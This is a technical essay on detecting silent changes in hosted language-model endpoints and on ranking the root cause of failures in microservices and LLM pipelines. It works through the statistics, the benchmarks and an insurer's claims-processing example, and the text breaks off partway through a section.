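At a temperature of 0.01, two tied tokens each have a probability of 50%. If a small change to the model moves the gap between their logits from 0 to 0.05, the probability of the higher-scoring token rises to 99.3%. At a temperature of 1, the same change would raise it to only 51.2%. For an ordinary input with a gap of 1, the top token's probability at a temperature of 0.01 is practically 100% before and after the change, so that input can't be used to detect it.

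Chauvin and colleagues look for border inputs, which are prompts that produce more than one answer at temperature zero. They send many very short prompts three times each and keep those whose answers differ. They then choose five of these prompts and sample each one 50 times as a baseline. Every later check samples each of the five three times. Three identical answers from one prompt are weak evidence of a change, because a prompt evenly split between two answers gives this result a quarter of the time by chance. The probability that all five prompts do so in the same check is (1/4)<sup>5</sup>, or about one in a thousand. On TinyChange models, the method reached an AUC of 0.87 for detecting a single step of fine-tuning.

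The researchers found border inputs on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the host Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion parameters. Border inputs are specific to a model, so a team may have to search for new ones after each change.

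The rank-based test by Zhu and colleagues suits a customer who can run a trusted copy of the model locally. It sends 100 prompts to the API once each and generates 100 answers to each prompt with the local copy. It scores every answer by how unlikely the local copy would be to produce those words, then ranks the API's answer among the local ones. If the two models are the same, these ranks spread evenly, so a cluster near one end is evidence of a difference. Because the prompts look like normal traffic, a provider would find it hard to recognise them and route them to a better model.

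The rank-based test performed better than the string kernel in most of the comparisons, but both mostly missed 8-bit quantization. The string kernel had detected 8-bit versions in experiments by Gao and colleagues, which used more and longer answers. The bigger restriction for the insurer is that the rank-based test needs the model's weights.

| Test | What it needs | Requests per check | Cost of hourly checks for a year | Small change that it detected |
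|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | text | 25, pooled over several checks | $146 | 8-bit quantization |
| *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* | log probabilities | 1, pooled over several checks | $0.14 | one step of fine-tuning |
| Chauvin and colleagues | text at temperature 0 | 15 | $2.20 | one step of fine-tuning |
| Zhu and colleagues | text and a local copy | 100 | not reported | 4-bit quantization, in some trials |

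The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices. The cheap probes leave out the insurer's own prompt and claims, so they can only show that the endpoint has changed. A practical arrangement is to run one of them every hour and send the full reference inputs once a month and whenever the probe raises an alarm.

The insurer should also check its contracts. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine providers restrict benchmarking, either explicitly or through broader clauses about competing products. It is unclear whether these restrictions cover monitoring one's own application.

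### Provider randomness and false alarms

Even at temperature zero and without any update, an endpoint can give different answers to the same input. The provider processes requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can slightly alter the calculation. Successive requests may also go to different hardware. If the insurer collects all its March answers within one hour and all its June answers within another, it may only be detecting a difference between two groups of servers. Collecting each sample over several days reduces this risk, and comparing two samples from March shows how much the endpoint varies when nobody has reported a change.

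*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports large differences in stability between hosts of the same model, Kimi-K2. In November 2025, nearly every check of DeepInfra's endpoint detected a change, while checks of the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, detected none. A change was also flagged at another host, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. DeepInfra's results are harder to interpret, because constant variation leaves no stable baseline for recognising a lasting change.

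False alarms also accumulate. A company that tests 20 unchanged components every week at the 5% level will average one false alarm a week, or 52 a year. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, ranging from none at OpenAI to 2.2 at Fireworks. At the average rate, 20 components would produce about 17 real changes a year, so three quarters of the alarms would be false even if the tests never missed a change.

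One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) uses it to test many features of a model's text at once, such as vocabulary and emotional tone. For 20 components, the level becomes 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025, which gives about one false alarm every 20 weeks. This stricter level requires a larger sample. With four answers per month to a single input, the smallest possible p-value is 2/70 = 0.029, so the test could never raise an alarm.

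This correction covers the tests within one week but not those in later weeks. To account for repeated testing, Leshin and colleagues convert p-values into e-values, which average at most 1 if nothing has changed. Large values are evidence of a change. If nothing has changed, a suitably constructed running total of them has at most a 5% chance of ever passing 20, however long the monitoring lasts. Their system sends 800 short requests per check. In controlled trials, it detected a new model version or 8-bit quantization at the next hourly check, but needed 18 checks to detect a change of temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

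The researchers who tracked log probabilities chose a very cautious threshold instead. They reported a change only if the statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average and also large in absolute terms. No provider confirmed any of the 37 changes they suspected. Two of the providers they contacted did not reply, and two declined to give details.

### Changes that the reference inputs miss

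A change to a model's weights usually affects its answers on many subjects. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on computer code, and their test detected the change more than half the time from the model's continuations of Wikipedia passages. Faults in the system around a model can affect a much narrower range of answers.

Anthropic's account of the Claude Code problems in spring 2026 shows that a test may detect only some kinds of change. Reference inputs sent to the API would have revealed none of the three changes. The caching bug occurred only in sessions that had been idle, so a test that starts a new session each time would never have triggered it. The bug passed code reviews and automated tests, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The instruction to write shorter replies had also passed several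 weeks of testing. Staff found its effect only when they removed lines from the system prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations.

Small losses of quality are hard to measure. A team needs roughly 2,900 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 77%.

The insurer should therefore send its reference inputs through the same product, host and settings as its real claims. Microsoft's Azure, for example, applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not, so a test of one is weak evidence about the other. The reference inputs should include long policies and claims that staff reopened after a break. When the mix of claims changes, the insurer can add new inputs with their own baseline, but it should keep the old ones so that it can still compare results with those from March.

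A fault may also affect only some requests. Chauvin and colleagues cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks, although they degraded 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak. If a share q of the answers comes from a faulty version, the MMD is only q² times what it would be if they all did. For 16%, that is 0.16² = 0.026, about one fortieth. If the provider always sends a given customer to the same servers, the insurer's test requests might all reach the faulty version, or none might.

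### Changes that do no harm

A low p-value is evidence that the answers differ, but it does not measure how much the difference matters. With enough answers, even a trivial change becomes statistically significant. For programming tasks, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relationship between the MMD of two models and the difference in their accuracy (R² = 0.39). In several cases the MMD was high while the accuracies were almost equal, often because both models failed nearly every task, but in different ways.

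Whether a change is harmless also depends on the component that receives the text. Suppose the extractor starts writing "Clause 6.2" instead of "6.2". Every answer is now different, so the string-kernel test will raise an alarm. A language-model summariser will probably still work, but a program that searches for a bare number at the start of each line may find no clauses.

After an alarm, the insurer should measure the share of exclusion clauses the extractor misses, because the next step relies on those clauses. If the share is still 5%, the extractor is an unlikely cause of the extra wrong approvals, though it may have changed in some other way that misleads the summariser. If the share has risen to 20% on the same claim files, the extractor has drifted in a way that could explain the extra wrong approvals. A swap test, which runs the same claims with the old and new extractor, can then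 show how many decisions the change affects.

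## How microservice engineers rank the likely cause

With only three models, the insurer can test each in turn. An online shop may run hundreds of services, so after an alarm its engineers first want a ranking of the most likely causes. RCA methods calculate this ranking from the telemetry recorded just before and during the failure. Researchers usually score the methods by top-1 accuracy, the share of failures in which the true cause ranks first. Some use Avg@5, the average of the top-1 through top-5 accuracies, which gives partial credit when the true cause ranks second to fifth.

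### Deviation scores

The simplest methods rank metrics by how far they have moved from normal:

z = |x − μ| / σ

The N-Sigma method ranks the metric with the highest z-score first. The z-score is (x − μ)/σ, where x is a reading during the failure, and μ and σ are the metric's mean and standard deviation beforehand. Engineers also use this formula as an alarm. Under the three-sigma rule, any reading more than three standard deviations from the mean counts as an anomaly.

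The z-score is reliable only if the engineer knows when the failure began. Suppose a service normally responds in about 100 milliseconds and a fault raises this to 300. With eight normal readings (98, 99, 99, 100, 100, 101, 101 and 102), the z-score of 300 is 163. If the alarm goes off two readings late, two readings of 300 are counted as normal. The mean rises to 140 and the standard deviation to 80, so the z-score drops to 2, below the three-sigma threshold.

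*BARO* (Pham, Ha and Zhang, 2024) uses two steps, the first of which estimates when the failure began. After each reading, it calculates the probability of every possible run length, which is the number of readings since the data's distribution last changed. The most likely run length grows by one with each reading until the distribution changes, so a drop marks a change point. BARO looks for change points only in response times and errors, which it models jointly, so it treats a holiday rush as normal if the extra traffic doesn't slow or break anything.

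The second step scores every metric, using the readings before the first change point as the normal period:

score = max<sub>t</sub> |x<sub>t</sub> − median| / IQR

The interquartile range (IQR) is the width of the middle half of the normal readings. A few stray values barely affect it or the median. In the example above, the score is 100 with the correct starting time and 80 with the late one, so the metric still stands out.

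Both scores assume that the faulty service's own metrics deviate most, and they work only if the cause has a metric. Pham gives the example of a misconfigured firewall that disrupts two services. BARO would rank those two services first, and an engineer would have to work back from them to the firewall.

### Graph ranking

MonitorRank and MicroRCA trace a delay from the front end back to its source with a random walk on a dependency graph:

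1. Build the graph, usually from recorded calls. MicroRCA then keeps only the part that contains anomalies.
2. Give each arrow from a caller to a called service a weight, for example according to how closely the called service's metrics follow the delay at the front end.
3. Start an imaginary walker at the front end and let it move along the arrows, with probabilities proportional to their weights. From time to time, return it to the start.
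4. Rank the services by the share of time that the walker spends at each.

This is a version of PageRank, the algorithm that Google developed to rank web pages. The share of time r<sub>j</sub> at service j satisfies

r<sub>j</sub> = (1 − α) v<sub>j</sub> + α Σ<sub>i</sub> r<sub>i</sub> P<sub>ij</sub>

where P<sub>ij</sub> is the probability of moving from service i to service j, α is the probability of continuing instead of restarting, and v<sub>j</sub> is the probability that a restart begins at j. Suppose the front end calls payment and search, whose arrows have weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Neither calls anything else, so the walker stays there until it restarts. With α = 0.8, it spends 72% of its time at payment, 20% at the front end and 8% at search.

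If nobody has recorded the calls, engineers can try to learn a graph from the metrics. The PC algorithm, a common choice, starts with a link between every pair of metrics. It removes a link if the two metrics are statistically independent after controlling for certain other metrics, then works out the direction of as many of the remaining links as it can.

Graph ranking assumes that the graph is correct and that trouble spreads from called services to their callers. Delays usually spread this way, but overload can spread in the opposite direction when a faulty caller floods a healthy service with requests.

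### Causal tests

CIRCA tests whether a metric changed by more than its parents can explain. Parents are the metrics with arrows pointing directly to it. A metric is a root cause if P(metric | parents) is different after the failure, which is the earlier definition of drift applied to a metric instead of a model. CIRCA normally derives its graph from the map of calls and from engineers' knowledge of how traffic, errors, response time and resource use affect one another. It then fits a regression to the normal data, which predicts each metric from its parents, and scores the prediction errors during the failure:

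score = max<sub>t</sub> |x<sub>t</sub> − x̂<sub>t</sub>| / σ<sub>e</sub>

Here x̂<sub>t</sub> is the prediction and σ<sub>e</sub> is the standard deviation of the prediction errors in normal operation.

In this invented example, a shop runs two copies of its payment service, A and B, which write to the same database. A load balancer splits about 1,000 requests per second between them, and the split varies widely from moment to moment. Each request normally causes one write. A faulty release makes copy A write some records twice, adding 250 writes per second. σ<sub>e</sub> is 5 for every metric with parents.

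| Metric, per second | Normal mean and SD | During the fault | z-score | Prediction from parents | CIRCA's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to A | 500 ± 100 | 500 | 0 | no parents | 0 |
| Writes by A | 500 ± 100 | 750 | 2.5 | 500, from requests to A | 50 |
| Writes by B | 500 ± 100 | 500 | 0 | 500, from requests to B | 0 |
| Writes to the database | 1,000 ± 15 | 1,255 | 17 | 1,250, from writes by A and B | 1 |

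The database has by far the largest z-score, although its change comes from the services that call it. When copy A gets more requests, copy B gets fewer, so the total is normally very steady and a rise of 255 is far outside its usual range. A rise of 250 is normal for copy A, so the three-sigma rule would not flag it. BARO's score would also put the database first, and a walker moving from callers to called services would end up there too. The conditional test puts copy A first and rules out the database, because an unchanged database should receive 1,255 writes from these two copies.

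Such reversals need special circumstances. If a cause c affects one other metric in proportion, so that effect = b × c + noise, then a shift of d in the cause gives the effect a z-score of

b·d / √(b²σ<sub>c</sub>² + σ<sub>noise</sub>²) ≤ d / σ<sub>c</sub>

The effect inherits the cause's shift and normal variability and adds its own noise, so its z-score cannot be larger than the cause's unless normal variations cancel out downstream, as in the example, or effects grow out of proportion, as when timeouts trigger repeated requests. A plain z-score should therefore work well in many ordinary failures.

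The conditional test is reliable only if the graph gives each component the right parents. If the shop's graph lacked the arrow from copy A to the database, the regression would predict the total from copy B alone. The database would then score about 17 and look like a second fault.

RCD treats the failure as an intervention on an unknown target. It adds a variable F to the data, which is 0 before the failure and 1 afterwards, and tests which metrics depend on it. If a metric changed only because other metrics did, its dependence on F disappears once the test accounts for them. The target stays dependent on F whichever other metrics the test includes. Testing every combination would take too long, so RCD divides the metrics into small groups, finds candidates in each, and repeats the search among the candidates. It needs the failure time and enough data for many independence tests, but not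 a complete graph.

*Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Microservices via Bayesian Root Cause Discovery* describes a method that learns a partial causal graph before the failure. The method then calculates the probability that each candidate is the cause, without listing every complete graph that fits the data.

### Trace methods

MicroRank and TraceRCA work with whole requests. They sort the traces into normal and abnormal ones, mainly by whether operations took longer than usual, and look for services that are unusually common in the abnormal traces. Software testers have long used similar formulas to find the line of code responsible for failed tests. One of them, the Ochiai score, is

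score = a<sub>s</sub> / √(A × n<sub>s</sub>)

where A is the number of abnormal traces, a<sub>s</sub> is the number of those that include service s, and n<sub>s</sub> is the number of all traces that include it. The score is high only if the service appears in most abnormal traces and most of its traces are abnormal. TraceRCA combines the same two shares and can also apply them to groups of services. MicroRank uses PageRank to give more weight to traces that pass through few operations, because these narrow down the suspects.

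Suppose 100 of 1,000 traces are abnormal. The payment service appears in 90 of the abnormal traces and 110 of the normal ones, so its score is 90 / √(100 × 200) = 0.64. The front end appears in every trace and scores 100 / √(100 × 1,000) = 0.32.

This comparison works only if requests take different routes, because services that handle every request all get the same score. The traces must also cover the faulty service. Pham notes that new services, closed-source components and services from other companies often produce no traces, so a method that relies on traces alone can't identify them as the cause.

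### The 2024 evaluation

*Root Cause Analysis for Microservices based on Causal Inference* (Pham, Ha and Zhang, 2024) compared nine algorithms that learn causal graphs and 21 RCA methods. The comparison used simulated data and three demonstration applications: the small online shops Online Boutique and Sock Shop, and Train Ticket, a booking system with 64 services. The researchers deliberately caused five kinds of fault in the applications, such as an overloaded processor or lost network packets, so they knew the true cause of each failure.

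The learned graphs were poor. Their best F1 score was 0.54 on graphs with 10 metrics and 0.38 on graphs with 50, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of reported arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows that the algorithm found. The algorithms were especially bad at working out the arrows' directions, which a walk towards the cause depends on.

The next table shows Avg@5 for some of the methods when given the exact time of the failure. The first two columns of results are for simulated data with 10 metrics, and the last two are for processor overload in real applications.

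| Method | RCD's simulator | CIRCA's simulator | Online Boutique | Train Ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| PC graph with PageRank | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| N-Sigma | 0.21 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| BARO | 0.22 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| CIRCA | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| RCD | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.91 | 0.08 |

Most combinations of a learned graph and a random walk or PageRank did little better than choosing at random. Earlier studies had missed this because they included no random baseline. CIRCA did much better on the real applications, although it was somewhat disadvantaged by having to use a graph from the PC algorithm because no call graph was available.

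Success on simulated data did not reliably predict success on real applications. RCD was excellent on data from its own simulator but no better than chance on Train Ticket, while BARO did badly on RCD's simulator and well on Train Ticket. RCD's simulator creates a fault by changing the conditional probabilities of one metric, whose values always stay between 0 and 5. Real faults in these applications usually cause surges, which deviation scores detect easily. For drifting models, BARO's failure on RCD's simulator is the more worrying result, because drift is well described as a change in a conditional distribution without a surge.

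An error of one minute in the failure time made some methods much less accurate. For processor overload on Train Ticket, N-Sigma's score fell from 0.81 to 0.03 and CIRCA's from 0.66 to 0. BARO's fell only from 0.90 to 0.81 because it uses the median and interquartile range. BARO and N-Sigma were also the fastest, at about a hundredth of a second per failure. CIRCA took over an hour on Train Ticket, which has 212 metrics.

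RCD needed plenty of data. On Online Boutique, its Avg@5 rose from 0.13 with one minute of readings to 0.79 with ten minutes. During an outage, engineers may not want to wait that long.

### Leads that reverse on individual systems

The same group later published a larger benchmark, *RCAEval* (Pham, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). It has 735 failures in the three applications, divided into three sets. RE1 has 375 failures and contains only metrics. RE2 has 270 failures and adds logs and traces. RE3 has 90 failures caused by bugs in the code, such as a missing function call or a wrong return value.

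In *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) audited three benchmarks, RCAEval, OpenRCA and PetShop. OpenRCA covers a bank, two markets and a telecom system. Its questions cover the faulty component, the reason and the time, and partly correct answers receive some credit. PetShop consists of one application under four traffic patterns, with faults that slow services down or make them unavailable. Hu, Liu and Fu counted each application or traffic pattern as a subsystem and ran 16 methods on 11 subsystems with 778 failures in total. They used RE1 for RCAEval and repeated some comparisons on RE2. The methods were 10 published ones, 3 simple rules used as probes, and 3 baselines that come with PetShop.

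Benchmarks usually rank methods by their average score over several subsystems, but the method with the highest average can still do worse under the conditions a particular operator faces. On PetShop, RCD's top-1 accuracy was 13.5 percentage points higher than BARO's on average. RCD led by 19, 38 and 13 points under three of the traffic patterns, but under high traffic it found none of the 26 causes, while BARO found four.

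Hu and colleagues compared each method's lead over another with the lead's spread, meaning its standard deviation across subsystems. On PetShop, the lead between RCD and BARO is 13.5 points, which is smaller than its spread of about 22. Among published methods, 14 of the 15 leads that exceeded their spread held on every subsystem, while 6 of the 8 leads that did not exceed their spread reversed on at least one.

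This pattern is partly arithmetic, because when an average is large relative to its standard deviation, few values can have the opposite sign. In a harder test, each subsystem was hidden in turn and the methods were ranked on the others. In 8 of 36 comparisons between neighbours in the ranking, the higher-ranked method was less accurate on the hidden subsystem. The spread on the remaining subsystems did not help predict these errors, because 4 of 19 choices were wrong when the lead exceeded the spread and 4 of 17 were wrong when it did not. The spread is therefore useful for describing a published comparison, but not for predicting which method will work on a new system. A safer approach is to deliberately cause a few faults in that system and see which methods find them.

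### Simple rules that win

The audit's probes are much simpler than most published methods. One picks the metric with the largest z-score. Another picks the service with the most metrics above a z-score of 3. The third, CD-1min, ranks each component by the largest relative change among its metrics that pass fixed thresholds. The table shows the top-1 accuracy of two probes and two published methods on RCAEval.

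| Method | Online Boutique, RE1 | Sock Shop, RE1 | Train Ticket, RE1 | Online Boutique, RE2 | Sock Shop, RE2 | Train Ticket, RE2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARO | 74% | 85% | 56% | 14% | 7% | 67% |
| CIRCA | 67% | 70% | 33% | 67% | 78% | 54% |
| Largest z-score | 50% | 74% | 42% | 78% | 84% | 41% |
| CD-1min | 73% | 93% | 28% | 73% | 94% | 79% |

No method in the table is best in every case. CD-1min beat every published method on Sock Shop in both releases, but on Train Ticket in RE1 it found only half as many causes as BARO.

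PetShop's own baselines performed best on the benchmark under all four traffic patterns. Ranking services by how strongly their metrics correlate with the symptom gave a pooled accuracy of 64%, compared with 44% for CIRCA, the best published method. PetShop's random-walk baseline found only one of the 68 causes. On OpenRCA, counting alerts had the highest pooled score, 19%, ahead of BARO at 13%. These methods were not designed for OpenRCA's questions, so Hu and colleagues wrote a program to convert their rankings into answers. A different conversion might change the order.

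BARO did much worse on RE2 than on RE1, although the applications are the same. RE2 also records disk activity for every service, and BARO ranked the disk activity of the application's database first in 77 of 90 failures on Online Boutique and 81 of 90 on Sock Shop, whatever the fault was. A likely reason is that a metric with very little normal variation has a tiny interquartile range, so even a modest burst of activity produces an enormous score. The true cause was still in BARO's top three for 88% of these failures on Online Boutique and 96% on Sock Shop. Engineers who add a new metric to their monitoring should therefore check that it doesn't rank first regardless of the fault.

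### Failures without an error message

Some scores came from methods that had failed to work. CausalRCA, which learns a graph with a neural network and then applies PageRank, relied on a function that a newer version of a software library had removed. The program caught the error and returned the metrics in the order of the input file's columns. Because this output looked like a normal ranking, the benchmark scored it as one. The error occurred in all 30 cases the auditors tested with the newer library, and never with the older one.

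A duplicated column heading in 50 of the 125 Online Boutique files in RE1 caused CIRCA to fail in the same way. Removing the duplicate raised CIRCA's accuracy on that application from 43% to 67%, which moved CausalRCA from 18 points ahead of CIRCA to 6 points behind. An engineer can catch this kind of failure by shuffling the columns and rerunning the method, because a ranking based on the data should not follow the new column order.

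The results also depended on the input file. For two of the applications, RE1 includes a raw file with hundreds of columns and a reduced file with far fewer. RCAEval's documentation matches the reduced file, but its program reads the raw one. On Sock Shop, CIRCA was 31 points ahead of RCD with the reduced file and 10 points behind with the raw one. Hu and colleagues also used the raw files at first, and noticed this only because BARO's results did not match the published figures.

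Excluding missing answers can also inflate a method's measured accuracy. TraceRCA and MicroRank crashed on 17 of the 90 Train Ticket failures in RE2. The *RCAEval* paper reports top-1 accuracies of 66% and 16% for them, but the auditors could reproduce those figures only by leaving out the crashes. Counting the crashes as wrong answers reduces the accuracies to 53% and 12%.

Readers of the original papers can rarely find such problems. Hu and colleagues examined 23 papers on RCA and could access the published files for 21 of them. None of those files included every method's output for each failure in the paper's main comparison.

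### Are the benchmarks too easy?

Even fair comparisons would overstate what the methods can do if the failures were easy. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this with a deliberately crude method, SimpleRCA, in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark*. SimpleRCA raises an alert for each metric above a threshold, each service that has become several times slower, and each service whose logs contain unusually many words such as "ERROR". It ranks the service with the most alerts first.

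SimpleRCA often matched or beat published methods on public benchmarks. On a Train Ticket dataset that came with the method Nezha, its top-1 accuracy was 93%, compared with Nezha's 87%. On the Sock Shop code faults in RE3, it reached 83%, while BARO found none of the causes. On Eadro's own Train Ticket data, SimpleRCA scored 81% and Eadro 99%, but Fang and colleagues attribute much of Eadro's success to similarities between the failures in its training and test data.

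The published comparison on RCAEval flattered SimpleRCA because the only other method it included was BARO. In RE2, SimpleRCA found 47% of causes on Online Boutique and 24% on Sock Shop, while BARO found 14% on each. But in the later audit, CIRCA found 67% and 78% on the same data. Picking the largest z-score did even better, so there is still reason to suspect that these failures are too easy.

To explain the results, Fang and colleagues classified 737 failures from the public benchmarks by where strong symptoms appeared, such as a metric or error count more than twice its normal average.

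- In 68% of failures, only the service with the fault had strong symptoms.
- In 18%, no service had strong symptoms.
- In 14%, another service had stronger symptoms than the faulty one.

Counting alerts is enough for the first group, and hardly any method can succeed on the second. Only the last group tests whether a method can trace a symptom back to a different service, which is the main reason for using a dependency graph.

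The researchers then built a harder benchmark. They injected 9,152 faults into a version of Train Ticket with 50 services and varied the simulated customers' behaviour. They kept only the 1,430 faults (16%) that made users' requests slower or more likely to fail. Chains of calls were up to seven deep, compared with two to five in the older benchmarks.

Eleven published methods had an average top-1 accuracy of 21% on these failures. MicroRCA did best with 37%, followed by BARO with 36%, while MicroRank scored 4%. SimpleRCA scored 28%, but it listed the true cause among its first five suspects in 80% of failures, more than any other method. Simple alert counts may therefore still be a good way to draw up a shortlist. MicroRCA's result also suggests that random walks can be useful if the graph comes from monitoring data about real connections. The walks that did no better than chance in 2024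 used graphs learned from metrics, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure that the graphs explain the different results.

Different methods failed on different faults. BARO and SimpleRCA were good at finding crashed containers and memory problems, which produce obvious signals. ShapleyIQ, which attributes delays using Shapley values, was almost perfect when the fault delayed web requests or responses, but poor on many other faults. Nezha relies on faults making certain events more frequent, so it can miss a service that has stopped and produces no events.

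The methods also did badly when a fault made a function return a wrong value, which is the closest equivalent in this benchmark to an extractor that omits a clause. The benchmark included even these failures only if they affected speed or success rates. A service that returned a wrong answer on time, with a success code, would not have counted as a failure.

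## What happens to these methods when the outputs are text

Microservice RCA works on numbers. In the standard formulation, which Scheinert, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Microservices*, restate, each component emits several telemetry signals over time, and a method searches these time series for the components that caused the failure. To use such a method, the insurer has to supply numbers for the extractor, the summariser and the decider. The methods differ in what they assume about these numbers, but most rely on some of the following:

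- Every component has a numeric signal that changes when the component is faulty.
- The signal has a stable normal range.
- Every step between the cause and the symptom looks abnormal.
- The metrics capture whatever one component passes to the next.

### A numeric signal for every component

A call to a language model produces numbers, such as its duration, token count and hardware load, but these measure how the text was generated rather than its content. The extractor can omit a clause without changing any of them.

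Scheinert and colleagues tested 24 methods, including random choice, on the software and hardware that serve a language model. They injected each of four faults 30 times and had the methods rank six components. N-Sigma ranked the right component first in every case of processor overload, in 93% of network delays and in 70% of memory leaks. The fourth fault cut a GPU's power limit from 300 to 150 watts. The model generated text more slowly, but the GPU's utilisation and memory use hardly changed. N-Sigma ranked the right component first in 17% of these trials, BARO and CIRCA in 20%, and RCD in 23%, the same as random choice.

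A change in the model itself would be even harder to find with these metrics. Scheinert and colleagues treat the served models as interchangeable workloads and call the choice of model irrelevant to their study. This makes sense for infrastructure research, but their data would not show an update that changed the model's answers without changing its speed.

The two trace methods also did badly. MicroRank never ranked the true cause first, and TraceRCA did so in at most 3% of cases for any fault. Both often picked the gateway that receives users' requests, because queues and delays build up there. The decider is in a similar position in the insurer's pipeline, since the wrong approvals first become visible in its output.

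### A stable normal range

A deviation score needs a normal range, but language models' response times vary widely even when nothing is wrong. Tan and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.962 between response time and the number of tokens generated. A request that takes four seconds may have a long answer, or it may be a two-second request that an overloaded processor has slowed down. Their system, LLMRCA, therefore predicts each request's normal duration from its token counts and sorts requests into classes by predicted duration. Without this step, its top-1 accuracy at finding the faulty component fell from 65.9% to 59.1% in a test with 100 different questions.

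Token counts are useful here because they determine most of the response time. No single number is as informative about a text's meaning. Two correct summaries of a policy can differ in every sentence, while a summary that omits the policy's exclusion may differ from a correct one by only a few words.

The insurer could instead track the share of summaries that mention the exclusion. A share can have a normal range, but it takes many claims to estimate and shifts with the mix of policies. The insurer also learns little from it about an individual request. An omission in June is not abnormal in itself, because the extractor made the same mistake in 5% of these claims in March.

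### Visible anomalies at every step

MicroRCA discards the parts of the graph that look normal before it searches for the cause. LLMRCA similarly accepts a metric, log or context value as a root cause only if a path connects it to the top of the request and every intermediate step on that path has a z-score above 1.

This rule suits delays, which usually spread along the chain of calls, but omissions spread differently. The summariser receives clauses 2.1 and 4.3 and condenses them accurately. Its summary has the usual length, arrives at the usual time and agrees with its input, so the summariser appears normal on every measure. The rule would discard the extractor, which is the true cause, because a normal step sits between it and the wrong approval.

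Better models can make this problem worse, because a fluent summariser turns an incomplete list of clauses into a paragraph that reads as complete. A less fluent one might leave an obvious gap that a check could detect.

### Metrics that capture what one component passes to the next

CIRCA and RCD test whether a component's output changed by more than its inputs can explain, so they do not need an anomaly at every step. In the earlier payment example, this test correctly ruled out the database as the source because the metrics recorded its exact input, the number of writes, but text is much harder to record as a metric.

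Suppose the insurer represents the extractor's output by its length and the decider's output by whether it approves the claim. For simplicity, the summariser passes on whatever it receives. As in the original example, the extractor misses 5% of exclusion clauses in March and 20% in June, and the unchanged decider approves 90% of claims when the clause is missing and 10% when it is present. When the extractor misses the clause, it returns a different clause of similar length, so its output averages 180 tokens in both months. The table shows the approvals for 1,000 claims with an exclusion clause in each month.

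| Claims compared | Approved in March | Approved in June |
|---|---|---|
| All claims, with the same output length | 140 of 1,000 (14%) | 260 of 1,000 (26%) |
| Claims where the clause is present | 95 of 950 (10%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| Claims where the clause is missing | 45 of 50 (90%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |

If the test accounts only for length, the decider's approval rate has risen by 12 percentage points, or about 6.7 standard errors, for inputs that look the same. The test would wrongly show drift in the decider and none in the extractor. A plain deviation score would give the same wrong result, because the extractor's metric has not moved. If the test accounts for the clause, the decider's rates are identical in both months, and only the number of omissions has changed, rising from 50 to 200.

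The same reasoning applies to any numeric summary of text. Let T be the extractor's text, D the decision, and F a variable that is 0 in March and 1 in June, as in RCD. The decider has not changed, so D is independent of F once T is known. But the telemetry contains only a number S calculated from T, such as its length. The test therefore works with

P(D | S, F) = Σ P(D | T) × P(T | S, F), summed over all texts T.

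The first factor is the decider's mechanism, which is the same in both months. The second is the mix of texts that share a given value of S, which drift in the extractor can change. D can then depend on F given S even though the decider is unchanged. This cannot happen if S contains everything in the text that affects the decision, or if the drift doesn't change the mix of texts behind each value of S. Length satisfies neither condition in the example. In general, a lossy numeric summary of text need not preserve the conditional independences that causal tests use.

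Statisticians have studied a simpler version of this problem. *A Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2024) considers three mutually dependent Gaussian variables, where the first and third are independent given the second. It proves that this independence disappears if the observer sees only which range the second variable falls in, as when a questionnaire records anxiety only as mild, moderate or severe. The paper corrects for this by estimating the correlations between the original variables from the coarse data, and *A Sample-Efficient Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version that needs less data. These corrections work because each category is a coarse measurement of an underlying number. The length of the extractor's output is not a coarse measurement of whether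 it contains the exclusion, so no such correction can recover the clause.

Lossy summaries can also hide drift. In the earlier case where the extractor improved and the decider got worse, the total stayed at 14%. If the output length also stayed the same, a test that accounts only for length would find no change in either component.

### How LLMRCA represents text

LLMRCA extends root cause analysis for microservices to applications built on language models. It covers both slow responses and bad answers. For each request, it builds a graph with four types of node.

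| Node | What it represents | Its value |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | an application, component or database | the duration of its span |
| Metric | a resource, such as a GPU's clock speed | the average over the minute before the request |
| Log | one type of log message | how often it occurred during the request |
| Context | a text or setting recorded in a span | for text, its token length or a similarity score |

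Edges connect each instance to the instances it calls and to its own metrics, logs and context. A language model proposes further edges between resource metrics. No edge connects one piece of text to the next, so the graph represents the flow of information through the application only in the values of the context nodes.

When LLMRCA looks for the cause of slow responses, it represents each text by its token length. For bad answers, it compares the user's question with the retrieved documents, and the documents with the answer. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, and LLMRCA calculates the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

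cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. LLMRCA treats low similarity between the question and the documents as a sign of bad retrieval, and low similarity between the documents and the answer as a sign of a problem in the model that writes the answer. It also uses a language model to judge whether the prompt is reasonable.

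The diagnosis works as follows:

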